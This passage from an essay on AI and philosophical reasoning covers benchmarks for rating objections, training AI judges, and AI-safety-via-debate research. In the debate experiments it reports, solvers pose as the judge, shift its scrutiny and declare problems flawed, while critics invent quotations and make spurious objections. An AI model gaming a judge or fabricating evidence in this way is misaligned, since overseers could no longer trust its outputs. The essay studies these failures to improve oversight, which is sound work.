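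People also matched Emery Cooper's ratings better than the models did. On 209 objections that Caspar Oesterheld also rated, his ratings were 0.139 away from her first ratings, and GPT-5's were 0.208 away. In the test with 52 objections, the experts' first ratings were 0.081 to 0.127 away from the final average, and GPT-5's were 0.169 away.

These results are now out of date. By August 2026 the dataset had grown to 1,461 objections to 560 texts, with 2,140 ratings. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, combined it with two other tests to produce a single score from 0 (random guessing) to 100. Claude Opus 5 scored highest, at 73.6 (margin of error 2.1). Scores had risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024 and showed no sign of levelling off.

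LMCA makes up 60% of the index, and the other 40% measures skills other than judging objections. Half of that 40% comes from ACCoRD, which checks whether a model's answers are consistent. For example, a model shouldn't rate two claims as more likely to be true together than either is alone. The other half comes from DTBench, which has 407 questions about decisions such as Newcomb's problem. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, these questions have objectively correct answers. The model Claude Fable 5 already answers 98% of them correctly. DTBench separately asks for opinions on disputed matters, such as whether to take one box or two, but the index leaves those out.

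The LMCA score is now the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average ratings, multiplied by 100, according to Epoch AI. Because the experts' own ratings vary, Cooper and colleagues estimate that even an ideal judge would score only about 85. The maximum score on the whole index is therefore about 91 (0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100). Opus 5 must have scored at least 56 on LMCA, because full marks on the other two tests would have contributed only 40 of its 73.6 points. No model had come close to 85, though the researchers loosely expect the leading scores to approach it in about a year.

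A correlation doesn't show whether a model rates objections too highly. If experts rate three objections at 0, 0.2 and 0.5 and a model rates them at 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, the correlation is perfect, even though the model rates every objection 0.4 too high, including the worthless one. Claude Opus 4.5 rated counterexamples too highly in this way. A writer who relies on a model with a high LMCA score could still end up repairing definitions that need no repair.

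### Does a trained judge learn content or style?

Training models on the experts' ratings might make them better judges. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* (2026) describes training Qwen 3.6-27B, a fairly small model, in this way. The model rated each objection with a single digit from 0 to 9, without writing out any reasoning, and the researchers averaged the digits, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. During training they rewarded the model for putting most of its probability near the expert's rating, so a near miss reduced the reward much less than a large error did.

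They split the data into training and test sets in five different ways, and each time the trained model ordered the test objections better than the original model did. On average, it closed about half of the gap between the original model and Claude Opus 4.8. In one of the five splits, the trained model's loss fell from 0.111 to 0.076 after three passes through the training data and to 0.053 after twelve. Further training doesn't always improve this skill. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained four models to avoid large gambles and found that their conceptual reasoning, as measured by LMCA, was largely unchanged. The improvement in Qwen therefore probably came from the experts' ratings.

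In this study Opus 4.8 did better when it reasoned first, with a loss of 0.050 compared with 0.065 when it answered at once. Qwen's loss fell only from 0.108 to 0.100 when it wrote out its reasoning. The results from 2025 compared long reasoning with shorter reasoning, so they don't contradict the Opus result.

Most of Qwen's gain came from rejecting bad objections, especially those that models had written. One test set contained 58 model-written objections that the experts had rated 0.1 or less. The original Qwen rated them 0.72 on average and gave 29% of them at least 0.9. It also overrated bad objections written by people, but gave only 10% of those at least 0.9. After training, it rated no bad objection of either kind that high.

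The model might have achieved this by learning to detect when objections fail, or by learning that objections in the fluent, confident style of a language model tend to get low ratings. The second approach would work fairly well on this dataset. Cooper and colleagues warn that the model-written objections are disproportionately weak, and that the long ones they wrote themselves are almost always strong. They also chose some of the model-written objections because automatic judges had overrated them, so the original Qwen may make mistakes more often here than it would elsewhere.

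The researchers tested these explanations by rewording the objections and by translating them into Mandarin. The trained model kept its advantage over the original on the reworded objections, so it hadn't just memorised phrases. In Mandarin, the trained model did worse than the original in two of the five versions. But the version with twelve passes did almost as well in Mandarin as in English, so short training may explain some of the failures.

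These tests rule out the simplest kind of reliance on style, but a paraphrase or translation preserves other features of an objection, such as its approximate length, the order of its points and how specific they are. If models tend to complain vaguely that a text ignores some complexity, those complaints will be just as vague in Mandarin. A judge that only marks down vagueness will often be right, since vague objections are usually poor, but it will fail to notice when a precise objection rests on a mistake.

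A more demanding test would use pairs of objections that are alike in length and style and differ only in their reasoning. The two Aunt Dahlia objections come close, because they open the same way and then target different premises. But the good one is more than three times as long as the bad one, so a judge that simply preferred longer objections would also rank them correctly.

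## When does an exchange reward persuasive but unsound arguments?

A judge that overrates weak objections does more harm if models learn from its verdicts, because they will then produce more of whatever it accepts, including arguments that are persuasive but unsound. How common these become relative to sound arguments depends on how often the judge accepts each kind and on how the models adapt.

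### How selection works

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose 30% of the arguments that speakers offer are sound, and a judge accepts 80% of the sound ones and 60% of the unsound ones. Out of 100 arguments, it accepts 24 sound ones and 42 unsound ones, so 36% of the accepted arguments are sound. If an opponent's objections cut the acceptance of unsound arguments to 20%, the judge accepts only 14 of them, and the sound share rises to 63%. In general, if a share *p* of the arguments is sound and the judge accepts a share *a* of the sound ones and *b* of the unsound ones, the sound share of what it accepts is

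*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

Suppose the speakers train on these verdicts, so that each kind of argument becomes more or less common in proportion to how often the judge accepted it. Even without an opponent, the share of sound arguments would keep rising, from 30% to 36%, then 43%, then 50%. It seems that any judge who slightly prefers sound arguments will eventually teach speakers to make them.

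But some unsound arguments are more persuasive than others. Suppose that out of 1,000 arguments, 300 are sound, 525 are unsound and clumsy, and 175 are unsound and slick. Without an opponent, the judge accepts half of the clumsy ones and 90% of the slick ones, which still averages 60% for unsound arguments. With an opponent, it accepts 10% of the clumsy ones and 50% of the slick ones, which averages 20%. In both cases it accepts 80% of the sound ones.

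| Rounds of training | Sound share without an opponent | Judge's acceptance rate without an opponent | Sound share with an opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 66% | 30% |
| 1 | 36% | 70% | 63% |
| 5 | 45% | 82% | 95% |
| 10 | 34% | 86% | over 99% |
| 20 | 14% | 89% | over 99% |

Without an opponent, sound arguments become more common at first because they replace clumsy ones. After about four rounds, persuasive but unsound arguments start to replace them. By round 20, only 14% of the arguments are sound, but the judge's approval is higher than ever. In the long run, sound arguments win only if the judge accepts them more often than it accepts the most persuasive unsound ones. Real models can also develop new kinds of argument during training, so a judge that meets this condition at the start may not meet it later.

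### What models learn from a judge

Training on human ratings creates this incentive too. According to Kenton and colleagues, a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues showed that such training can encourage convincing but factually flawed answers. In Kenton and colleagues' own mathematics experiment, the solver working alone followed the same pattern as the speakers in the table.

Besides writing comments that posed as the judge, the solver adopted an authoritative tone, relied on shortcuts and declared some problems flawed. The judge's behaviour also changed, although the researchers never retrained it. Its written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, and it accepted claims that the solver hadn't justified. The solver seems to have learned to write in a way that led the judge to check less.

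When Kenton and colleagues trained models on only a fifth of the problems, they found that skill at convincing the judge carried over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill. They suggest that a judge may have the same weaknesses whatever the question, whereas each type of problem needs its own mathematics. If that is also true in philosophy, a model that learns to impress a judge on free will could use the same tricks on justice, but it would have to learn the arguments there separately.

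An added critic can also exploit the judge. Kenton and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which the solver's accuracy rose during training but the critic learned to win with spurious criticisms. Kenton and colleagues point out that the questions in that experiment were easier and the solver could already answer most of them, which they think is why the researchers had to limit how long it could reason. They still think debate training will probably lead the players to exploit the judge unless researchers restrict them.

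In the illustrative example, the opponent's objections led the judge to accept fewer unsound arguments, with no effect on sound ones. Spurious objections lead the judge to accept fewer sound arguments too. If the judge accepted 30% of sound arguments and 20% of unsound ones, 39% of the accepted arguments would be sound, only slightly more than the 36% without an opponent. An engineer who only wants the solver's final answer might tolerate bad criticism if the answers improve, but people doing philosophy often want the objections as much as the conclusion.

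When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words, the critic made up quotations from the solver and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. These claims, often in bold type or capitals, easily swayed the judge. With the stronger judge, the critic more often pointed out steps that the solver really had skipped, though it also quibbled about wording, such as whether a problem was about real or complex numbers.

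Letting the solver reply helped the weaker judge. The solver's replies also used capital letters and accusations, but the judge went back to looking at the mathematical details, and its verdicts stayed reliable for longer. The solver was nearly as accurate as it was with the stronger judge and no reply. With the stronger judge, a reply made no difference. The right of reply that every seminar speaker has may therefore matter most when the audience can't check the objection itself.

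### How AI persuades people

Human listeners have different weaknesses from model judges. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with several groups of people who had strong incentives to persuade. These groups included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. Members of the public rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a person or an AI, and then rated their agreement again.

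The elite debaters moved people's ratings by 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, and AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate test with real money, AI raised the average donation out of a £1 bonus by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

The AI wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had extra coaching. The limits also cut the number of checkable factual claims it made per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims.

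People were poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether the listener thought the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones.

These results don't show that the AI's arguments were unsound. The proposals had no agreed right answer, and an argument can make a good case for its conclusion despite a false claim, or fail to support it even when every claim is true. The link between the number of claims and persuasion is also partly a correlation, because the limits on the AI changed the length and speed of its replies as well as the number of claims. But the study shows that a listener who can answer back isn't an adequate check. The AI may have replied too fast for that check to work, because a person who reads a dozen claims at once can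 question only one or two before the next message arrives.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. We don't know whether people had found faults in the arguments or just forgotten them.

Nobody argued the other side in those conversations. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rhetoric still works when someone does. The study used four detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Each of 369 people judged one debate. In some versions, the researchers rewrote one side's speeches to add jargon, extra length, fallacies such as false dilemmas, or an early framing to anchor the judge. They rewrote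 the true and false accusations equally often.

The rewriting moved verdicts towards the altered side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the separate techniques were similar, but each was based on too few judgements to rule out chance, so the evidence that rhetoric can influence a debate is stronger than the evidence about any one technique.

Two design choices probably made the effect larger than it would be in an ordinary debate. Liu and colleagues kept an altered debate only if it had swayed at least one of six model judges towards the altered side and none away from it. They also left the other side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent replied to the original argument and couldn't point out the new fallacy or ask what the jargon meant. The study shows that hearing both sides doesn't reliably make judges discount rhetoric, but it didn't test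 what happens when an opponent attacks the rhetoric directly, which is the main thing we would want an opponent to do.

### Can a persuasive model judge an argument?

*The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (de Wynter and Yuan, 2025) tested whether a model that can argue well can also spot bad arguments. It used 51 debates, most of them between a person and a model. Five professional annotators assessed the reasons and arguments in each transcript and chose a winner, and four models then did the same.

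Some participants changed their minds after debating a model, and many found it a satisfying opponent. But the models' assessments of arguments often differed from those of human annotators. Their agreement, measured by weighted Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0 (no better than chance) to 0.6, depending on the model and the question. Models often labelled an argument as giving no reasons when people thought it did. On average, the models chose the player whose arguments they had scored higher in only 55% of debates, compared with 73% for people.

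The models also called a draw in at most 4% of the debates, while people did so in 24%. A judge that picks a winner when the arguments are equally good or equally bad rewards one side for something other than its reasoning.

The annotators agreed closely about the arguments (0.86) but much less about who had won (0.41). This fits Cooper and colleagues' suggestion that people find arguments easier to assess than conclusions. It is also a reason to train models on ratings of individual arguments, where possible, rather than on judgments of who won.

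de Wynter and Yuan conclude that models can debate convincingly without understanding what they are doing. That goes further than their evidence. Disagreeing with annotators may come from using a different standard, and 51 debates is a small sample. The models are also old, and the rise in LMCA scores shows that newer ones are much better at rating philosophical objections. But the experiment does show that persuasiveness and judgement can come apart, so we can't assume that training a model to win debates will make it a better judge of them.

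A judge's confidence may help identify which verdicts to trust. In the study by Carro and colleagues, 61% of the people who read debates were right afterwards, compared with 74% of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. Researchers could therefore ignore low-confidence verdicts. However, the debaters in that study had not trained against these judges. Rewarding speakers according to the judge's confidence would give them a reason to raise it whether or not they are right.

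### Errors that nobody can find

In the cases above, the opponent could in principle have pointed to the mistake. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported a harder problem from debates with human debaters and judges. A dishonest debater could often build an argument whose fatal error was very hard to locate. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem and had no solution to it.

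This problem can arise even in arithmetic. In the earlier debate about how many primes there are up to 1,000, the opponent could always find a half with the wrong total. Suppose instead that a debater claims a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two enormous primes. The opponent can use a quick test to show that the number isn't prime, but the judge may not understand the test, and it doesn't reveal the factors.

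The debater argues that if the number weren't prime, it would have a factor no larger than its square root. The debater then divides the numbers from 2 up to that square root into 1,000 ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these claims is false. To find it, the opponent would have to work out which range contains the factor, and no known method can do that for a number like this in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. An opponent who picks a range at random will miss the false claim 999 times out of 1,000.

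The debater making the argument may not know which claim is false either, so cross-examination won't reveal it. The judge hears one side offer 1,000 plausible claims and the other insist that there must be a mistake somewhere. If the judge rejects that complaint, the unsound argument wins, but if the judge accepts it, a dishonest debater can use the same complaint against any long argument, including a correct one.

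Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose changing the opponent's task. One model, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability of being true, instead of having to find the false one. The prover then challenges one of these probabilities by breaking that claim down further. The process repeats until the claims are simple enough for a judge to check.

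In the example, the estimator could give each of the 1,000 claims a 99.9% probability of being true. The 0.1% chance of error on each claim adds up to one expected false claim, which matches the actual number. The prover can't exploit these estimates because it can't identify which claims should have a higher or lower probability. The estimator can therefore resist the argument without finding the error.

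The method assumes stability, which means that an argument shouldn't depend on arbitrarily small changes in the estimated probabilities, as the researchers explain in a post also called *Prover-Estimator Debate*. The argument about the 600-digit number does depend on them, since it works if every claim is certain and fails if each is only 99.9% likely. The protocol would reject an argument of this form even if the number were prime, so an honest prover would have to find a more robust one. The researchers say that the method needs stability to be useful but not to be safe. Without it, the protocol would still discourage dishonesty, but it might fail to recognise some truths.

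Short philosophical arguments often meet this condition. If we are 90% sure of each of the two premises in the argument against free will, and treat them as independent, we should be 81% sure that both are true. Raising our confidence in one premise to 91% raises that figure only to about 82%.

Longer arguments are more fragile. If an argument needs 20 independent steps and we are 98% sure of each, the chance that they all hold is 67%. If we are 95% sure, it is 36%. Nobody can measure their confidence in a philosophical premise to within three percentage points, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that wording alone can move philosophers' judgements by far more than that. A cumulative case, in which several separate reasons support the same conclusion, is more stable because if one reason fails, the others still support the conclusion.

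The paradox of the heap is an ancient argument with a hidden flaw. Ten thousand grains of sand make a heap, and removing one grain from a heap always leaves a heap, so after 9,999 removals a single grain is still a heap. The conclusion is absurd, but nobody has found a step that most philosophers agree is false. An estimator could give each step a probability of 99.99% and so reject the conclusion without saying where heaps end. Some philosophers defend an answer like this, but others deny that vague claims have probabilities in this sense, and the protocol can't settle that dispute.

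A bigger obstacle is that the smaller claims must eventually reach something a judge can check. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) lists this among the protocol's assumptions, along with stability and an estimator that plays close to its best strategy. A judge could check a proposed factor of the 600-digit number by division. The argument against free will ends, as it did in judged debate, at a premise that no calculation can test. Nobody can show that an estimator was wrong to give that premise a probability of 20% or 80%, and the prover gains nothing by picking it.

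Guan and Hou also tried the protocol with language models, using questions about long texts. A larger model checked the final claims, and training rewarded the prover for exposing bad estimates and the estimator for accurate ones. The method failed to produce truthful reasoning. Instead, the players exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into exchanges that conveyed little. Guan and Hou argue that the protocol's incentives are hard for models to learn and that small scale isn't the whole explanation. But they used a model with only about one billion weights, and its estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability. Their result suggests that a proof about ideal players may not apply to trained ones, though larger models might do better.

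### When can an opponent expose rhetoric?

The strongest argument for having an opponent is how easily a lone speaker can persuade a judge of a wrong answer. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) found that an untrained GPT-4 Turbo judge agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time, even though the consultant had not yet been trained to persuade it. The consultant argued for the right answer only half the time, so the judge must have accepted at least 44% of the wrong answers, even if it accepted every right one. When Arnesen and colleagues trained models to win debates against copies of themselves, the judge became more accurate.

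An opponent has an advantage because one good objection can defeat a long speech. A persuader who makes 37 claims may overwhelm a listener, but an opponent who has time to prepare can ignore 36 of them and attack the one on which the conclusion depends. An opponent can also point out that a term of jargon adds nothing, or that a dilemma leaves out a third option, and a judge can then often see the flaw without being an expert.

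Competition alone doesn't protect a judge from persuasive but unsound arguments. Kenton and colleagues showed the judge two solutions side by side and rewarded the one it preferred; neither solution included criticism of the other. The solver learned to exploit the judge even faster than when it worked alone, because the judge chose partly on grounds other than correctness. Asking the solver to set out its work in short numbered steps didn't help either, although this should have made gaps easier to see. In the main experiment, a critic seems to have protected the judge by reading the solution, looking for a fault and adapting as the solver improved. Critics that didn't train alongside the solver did little or no good in early trials.

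The critic must also know something the judge doesn't. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found that debate reliably helped only when the critic could tell right answers from wrong ones better than a judge who had read only the opening argument. The judge's general capability didn't predict whether debate would help. The judge also had to check the critic's objection rather than summarise it as testimony. They didn't train the models, so their result applies to single debates, not to what speakers would learn over time.

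A critic that knows the truth may still fail to convince the judge. In one test, Kenton and colleagues used an answer key to reward a critic for saying whether solutions were correct, and it learned to do this reasonably well. When they rewarded it for persuading the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were too hard to change or too inconsistent for the critic to learn from. Similarly, some of the French schoolchildren could do the sum about the stamp but couldn't explain it to their group.

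Length limits keep a judge from being overwhelmed, but they can also rule out an objection the judge needs to hear. Kenton and colleagues worry that 150 words may be too few to explain a subtle error. In philosophy, showing that a word has changed its meaning between two premises can take a page. A written exchange without a time limit might be a better compromise, since the judge could read a long objection slowly and check it against the original text.

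Some philosophical objections meet these conditions. When a critic makes the mistaken objection to Aunt Dahlia's first premise, the defender can ask the judge to reread the premise, which stays the same however confidently the critic argues.

The strength of the objection about the person born without legs depends instead on the judge's intuition about freedom. A speaker trained on the judge's verdicts about such objections will learn which intuitions the judge has and how to appeal to them. An opponent can offer a competing intuition, but can't show the judge that the first one is mistaken.

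## Can philosophical skill be trained without known answers?

Philosophy students also learn from judges, the teachers who comment on and grade their arguments. On questions such as whether people have free will, teachers don't know the right answer, so they can't reward students for reaching it. They might only teach students to write what teachers like to read, much as a weak judge trains a model to write whatever the judge accepts. Yet many philosophers believe that their students become better thinkers, and there is some evidence that they do. If people can learn this skill without known answers, perhaps models can too.

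### How do philosophers learn?

Students learn partly by imitation. After watching a good philosopher answer a counterexample by drawing a distinction, a student can try the same move on another thesis without having a rule for when it works. Language models imitate on a huge scale, since they learn by predicting text that people wrote. They may pick up judgements they couldn't have reached alone. In *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), a guest essay for the research organisation Forethought, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog thinks a model that has never felt pain will probably still learn from human writing that pain is bad. But a learner who only imitates will copy mistakes as readily as good moves.

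Comments on particular steps help correct those mistakes. If a teacher writes "this conclusion doesn't follow" beside one line of an essay, the student knows what to fix, whereas a low grade could be due to any part of the essay. Students also practise skills that teachers can check, such as testing whether an argument in formal logic is valid. Where there is nothing to check, agreement among experts gives students a standard. Teachers who disagree about a conclusion can still agree that an argument for it is bad, as the experts who rated objections for Cooper and colleagues often did.

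Ricco (2025), in *Argumentative Reasoning*, reviews research on children and students and finds that skill in argument, whether it develops with age or through training, is associated with better academic results. But good students may also be more likely to learn to argue well, so studies need to compare people before and after training.

### A seminar at Princeton

*Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (Cullen, Fan and colleagues, 2018) describes a 12-week seminar that trained first-year students at Princeton University to diagram arguments from real philosophical texts, including Thomson's paper on abortion. Each claim in a diagram has its own box. Premises that support the conclusion only in combination go in one group, and premises that support it separately go in different groups.

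The earlier argument against free will, for example, needs both of its premises. A student who draws them as two separate reasons has misread the argument, because refuting either premise defeats it. A teacher can correct the diagram without having a view about free will.

In class, students worked in groups of two or three while the teachers went around helping them. They also spent about five and a half hours a week on problem sets. They got advice on a draft of their diagrams, revised them, and then received written comments on the finished version, often with a model solution. The teachers rarely explained the readings. They withheld grades during the semester so that students would focus on the comments.

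Between 2013 and 2017, 105 students took the seminar. For comparison, the researchers recruited 56 other first-year students, looking mainly for people who had wanted to join but couldn't get a place. Both groups answered logical reasoning questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT) at the start and end of the semester. These questions have correct answers, and their passages were very different from the seminar texts. On average, seminar students got 2.6 more questions right on the second test than on the first, and the comparison group got 0.5 more. These gains differed by 0.71 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 1.04). The seminar students had started slightly lower, so they had more room to improve. After adjusting for this, their advantage was 1.5 questions.

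The researchers also compared 15 essays by seminar students with 44 from a lecture course with the same readings and topics. A grader who didn't know who had written them rated the seminar essays higher, with an effect size of 0.87 (0.26 to 1.48). The seminar essays averaged 7.5 on a nine-point scale for understanding of the arguments, and the lecture essays averaged 5.8. This comparison is weaker than the LSAT comparison because it had no earlier essays as a baseline, so the seminar students may already have been better writers.

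Cullen and colleagues couldn't assign students to the seminar at random. They recruited people who had wanted to join as a comparison group, which makes it less likely that the seminar students were keener to begin with but doesn't rule it out. The comparison group also had no intensive training in argument analysis, so we can't tell whether the diagrams helped or whether ten hours a week of practice with comments would have worked as well without them. This matters less for training models, because under either explanation students improved through practice and feedback on texts whose conclusions nobody could mark right or wrong.

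### Do philosophy degrees make people better thinkers?

People who reason well may be more likely to study philosophy in the first place. In *Does Studying Philosophy Make People Better Thinkers?* (2024), Prinzing and Vazquez found that students in the first week of an introductory course already did far better than the general population on puzzles with tempting wrong answers. They concluded at the time that there was no strong evidence either way about the effect of studying philosophy.

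Prinzing and Vazquez (2025) tried again with much more data in *Studying Philosophy Does Make People Better Thinkers*, using surveys of 649,511 American students, 4,843 of whom majored in philosophy. The students reported on themselves when they started college and again before they graduated. Philosophy majors were clearly self-selected, since students who scored one standard deviation higher on the verbal part of the SAT, a college entrance test, had 57% greater odds of choosing the major.

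The researchers then compared philosophy majors with other students, adjusting for earlier results. For the GRE and LSAT, the admissions tests for graduate and law school, they adjusted for SAT scores. For two questionnaires, one on habits such as curiosity and rigour and one on openness to other views, they adjusted for students' answers as freshmen.

| Measure at the end of college | Philosophy majors compared with others | Effect size | Rank among majors |
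|---|---|---|---|
| GRE Verbal | 573 and 540 points | 0.48 | 1st of 57 |
| LSAT | 157 and 155 points | 0.35 | 1st of 57 |
| Habits of mind | Higher | 0.24 | 1st of 62 |
| Openness to other views | Higher | 0.21 | 6th of 62 |
| GRE Quantitative | No clear difference | – | 30th of 57 |

The result for mathematics makes it less likely that philosophy majors were just cleverer or harder-working in general. Prinzing and Vazquez also looked for signs that only the strongest philosophy students had taken the GRE and LSAT, and found none. But they point out that the SAT has no section on logical reasoning. If students who were already good at logic chose philosophy, adjusting for SAT scores wouldn't fully remove their advantage. Cullen and colleagues avoided this problem by giving the same kind of test twice, though to far fewer people.

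Philosophical training therefore probably makes people better at analysing arguments. Neither study measured whether it makes their philosophical views more accurate. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that philosophers' judgements about cases were no more stable than other academics', so training may improve people's reasoning from premises more than their choice of premises.

Models already get some of the same training. DebateLab@KIT, a computational philosophy project, generates exercises from a collection of argument diagrams. A program can damage a diagram for a model to repair, with the original as the answer. This trains the model to see how claims are connected, as the Princeton problem sets did for students. But the original diagram may contain false premises, so developers need another source of feedback to train a model's judgement of premises.

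### Wei Dai's reasons for doubt

In early 2024, image generators often drew hands with four or six fingers in otherwise good pictures. Wei Dai (2024), in *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, argues that AI could be bad at philosophy for similar reasons, and that this problem will be harder to fix. Good pictures of hands made up a tiny part of the training data, just as good philosophy is a tiny part of what people write. But developers could take more photographs of hands, they understood how hands work, and anyone could see when a picture was wrong. Nobody can quickly produce more good philosophy or say exactly what its method is, and people often can't tell whether an argument is an improvement.

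Image generators have since become much better at hands, as Dai expected. His argument about philosophy depends mainly on the lack of a known method for doing it. Mathematicians can state the rules of proof in logic and set theory. For science, Dai cites Solomonoff induction, an idealised rule for prediction that gives more weight to theories that shorter programs can express. Both are imperfect, but he knows of nothing comparable for philosophy. If developers knew what made philosophical reasoning reliable, they could train models to reason that way. Without that knowledge, they must rely on examples and ratings, and they may not notice if a model has learned only to sound like a philosopher.

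Dai fears that AI will speed up science and technology while philosophy falls behind. He also fears that models will seem to get better at philosophy without improving enough. When he wrote, almost nobody trusted models with philosophy, but people might start to, and it could then be hard to persuade them to stop.

*Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026) describes the opposing view of Williamson, a former professor of logic at Oxford, who thinks philosophy differs from other sciences no more than they differ from one another. In his view, its methods overlap with theirs, and thousands of researchers of varying ability advance it in small steps. If he is right, AI that can automate mathematics and physics should be able to automate philosophy too, with many copies working on separate problems at once. The post still says Dai is more likely to be correct. Dai replied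 by asking why, if philosophy is just another science, we understand its nature so much less well than that of other sciences.

Williamson could be right about how people do philosophy, and Dai could still be right that models will lag behind. Developers can train a model on mathematics with a program that checks its answers, and on some scientific questions with the results of experiments. Even if philosophers reason much as mathematicians do, no program can check a model's answer to the question of whether a determined choice can be free.

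Models' ratings of philosophical objections have come steadily closer to those of experts since late 2024, which is evidence against the most pessimistic version of Dai's argument. People can recognise quality in individual arguments well enough to teach it. But a model that agrees with experts will also share their mistakes, and rising scores could lead people to trust it too soon.

Models could exchange any number of objections and replies, but good judgement would be as scarce as before, because somebody would still have to decide which objections are good. Dai suggests training one model purely to persuade, then subtracting the resulting weight changes from another model so that the second relies less on tricks. But sound arguments persuade people too, so unless researchers can separate them from tricks, they may remove some of the skill they want to keep.

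### A ladder of graders

Bentham's Bulldog is more hopeful than Dai. We know some things that no experiment can verify, such as that the universe didn't begin five minutes ago with false signs of age. Evolution gave people general abilities that turned out to work for philosophy, even though it didn't select for this kind of knowledge. Developers who aim directly at philosophical skill might therefore do better than evolution did by accident. Bentham's Bulldog thinks there is perhaps a 60% chance that people could in principle build AI that finds the right answers to important moral questions, but doesn't say when.

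The argument from evolution makes philosophical knowledge seem possible, but it doesn't establish how much we have. Almost everyone accepts that the universe is old, but Bentham's Bulldog also claims to know the answer to the Sleeping Beauty problem, a probability puzzle that still divides philosophers.

One of the essay's proposals starts with human philosophers, who would grade a model's arguments for skill, not for agreement with their own views. The model's developers would train it to earn better grades. If the philosophers can recognise work better than their own, the model should become somewhat better than most of them. It would then grade the next model, which would grade the one after that. The proposal assumes that recognising good philosophy is easier than producing it. For example, many people can see that the moral philosopher Derek Parfit wrote very good philosophy, but few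 could write at his level.

Appreciating the good objection about Aunt Dahlia's beliefs is easier than thinking of it, but seeing an argument's merits may not be enough to grade it. In chess, checking that a move is the best one is about as hard as finding it, because you have to consider every reply. Grading an argument is similar if the argument's quality depends on whether anyone can answer it. A grader may spot a fault quickly, but to be confident there isn't one, they have to search for objections as thoroughly as the best critic would. Most people who admire Parfit didn't have to do this, because other philosophers have been criticising his work for decades.

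Logical positivism shows what could go wrong. Its proponents held, roughly, that a statement is meaningful only if it is true by definition or can be tested by observation. Serious philosophers once believed this, but Bentham's Bulldog cites its falsehood as an example of something philosophers now plausibly know. Graders in the 1930s who rewarded skill would have given leading positivists high marks, and deservedly so. If those graders had trained the first model, it might have learned to dismiss many good questions as meaningless, and then marked down the next model for asking them.

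Such errors needn't grow without limit. Suppose each generation adds 2 points of error to the grading standard and keeps a share *r* of the error it inherited. After *n* generations the total error is

2 × (1 + *r* + *r*² + … + *r*ⁿ⁻¹).

If no generation corrects anything, *r* is 1 and the error reaches 20 points after ten generations. If each generation corrects half the error it inherits, the error never exceeds 4 points. Each generation must find some of its teachers' mistakes, but the graders don't have to be perfect.

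Random grading mistakes matter little because they tend to cancel out over many grades, but shared ones do not, such as a preference for long answers or a false premise that every grader accepts. To correct a shared mistake, a new model has to argue against the people or models grading it. Grading for skill should allow this in principle, since a model can earn a high mark for a skilful attack on its graders' assumptions, but the graders may not recognise the attack as skilful.

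A reader replying to Dai's post gives an extreme example. If a model wrote like the French philosopher Jacques Derrida, analytic philosophers, who are dominant in English-speaking countries, would say it was doing bad philosophy. Phenomenologists, who belong to a rival tradition, would say the same about a model that wrote like an analytic philosopher. Two ladders with different philosophers at the bottom could therefore lead to very different models, each with excellent grades. Dai agreed that this is hard. He would like to understand what each tradition is doing before choosing between them, but guesses that if time runs out, developers will choose by their own taste.

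Bentham's Bulldog suggests training several models separately and trusting them where they converge. How much this helps depends on how likely the models are to agree on something false. Suppose we are 50% confident in a view, and the models would agree on it 90% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were false. Their agreement should then raise our confidence to 90%. But if the models learned from the same texts, they might agree on the view 60% of the time even if it were false, and their agreement should then raise our confidence only to 60%. The models may also fail to converge, because, as Bentham's Bulldog admits, an ideal follower of Kant and an ideal utilitarian could be equally good philosophers.

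A model could grade an argument more easily after reading another model's objections and the author's replies, because it wouldn't have to think of every objection itself. Models could also comment on every line of a draft, which few teachers have time to do. But the grader would still have to decide whether the replies were adequate, and the exchange wouldn't reveal a false premise that all the models accepted. Human philosophers could grade a sample at every stage to check that the grading standard hadn't drifted, but only for as long as they could follow the arguments.

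### Choosing methods by their results

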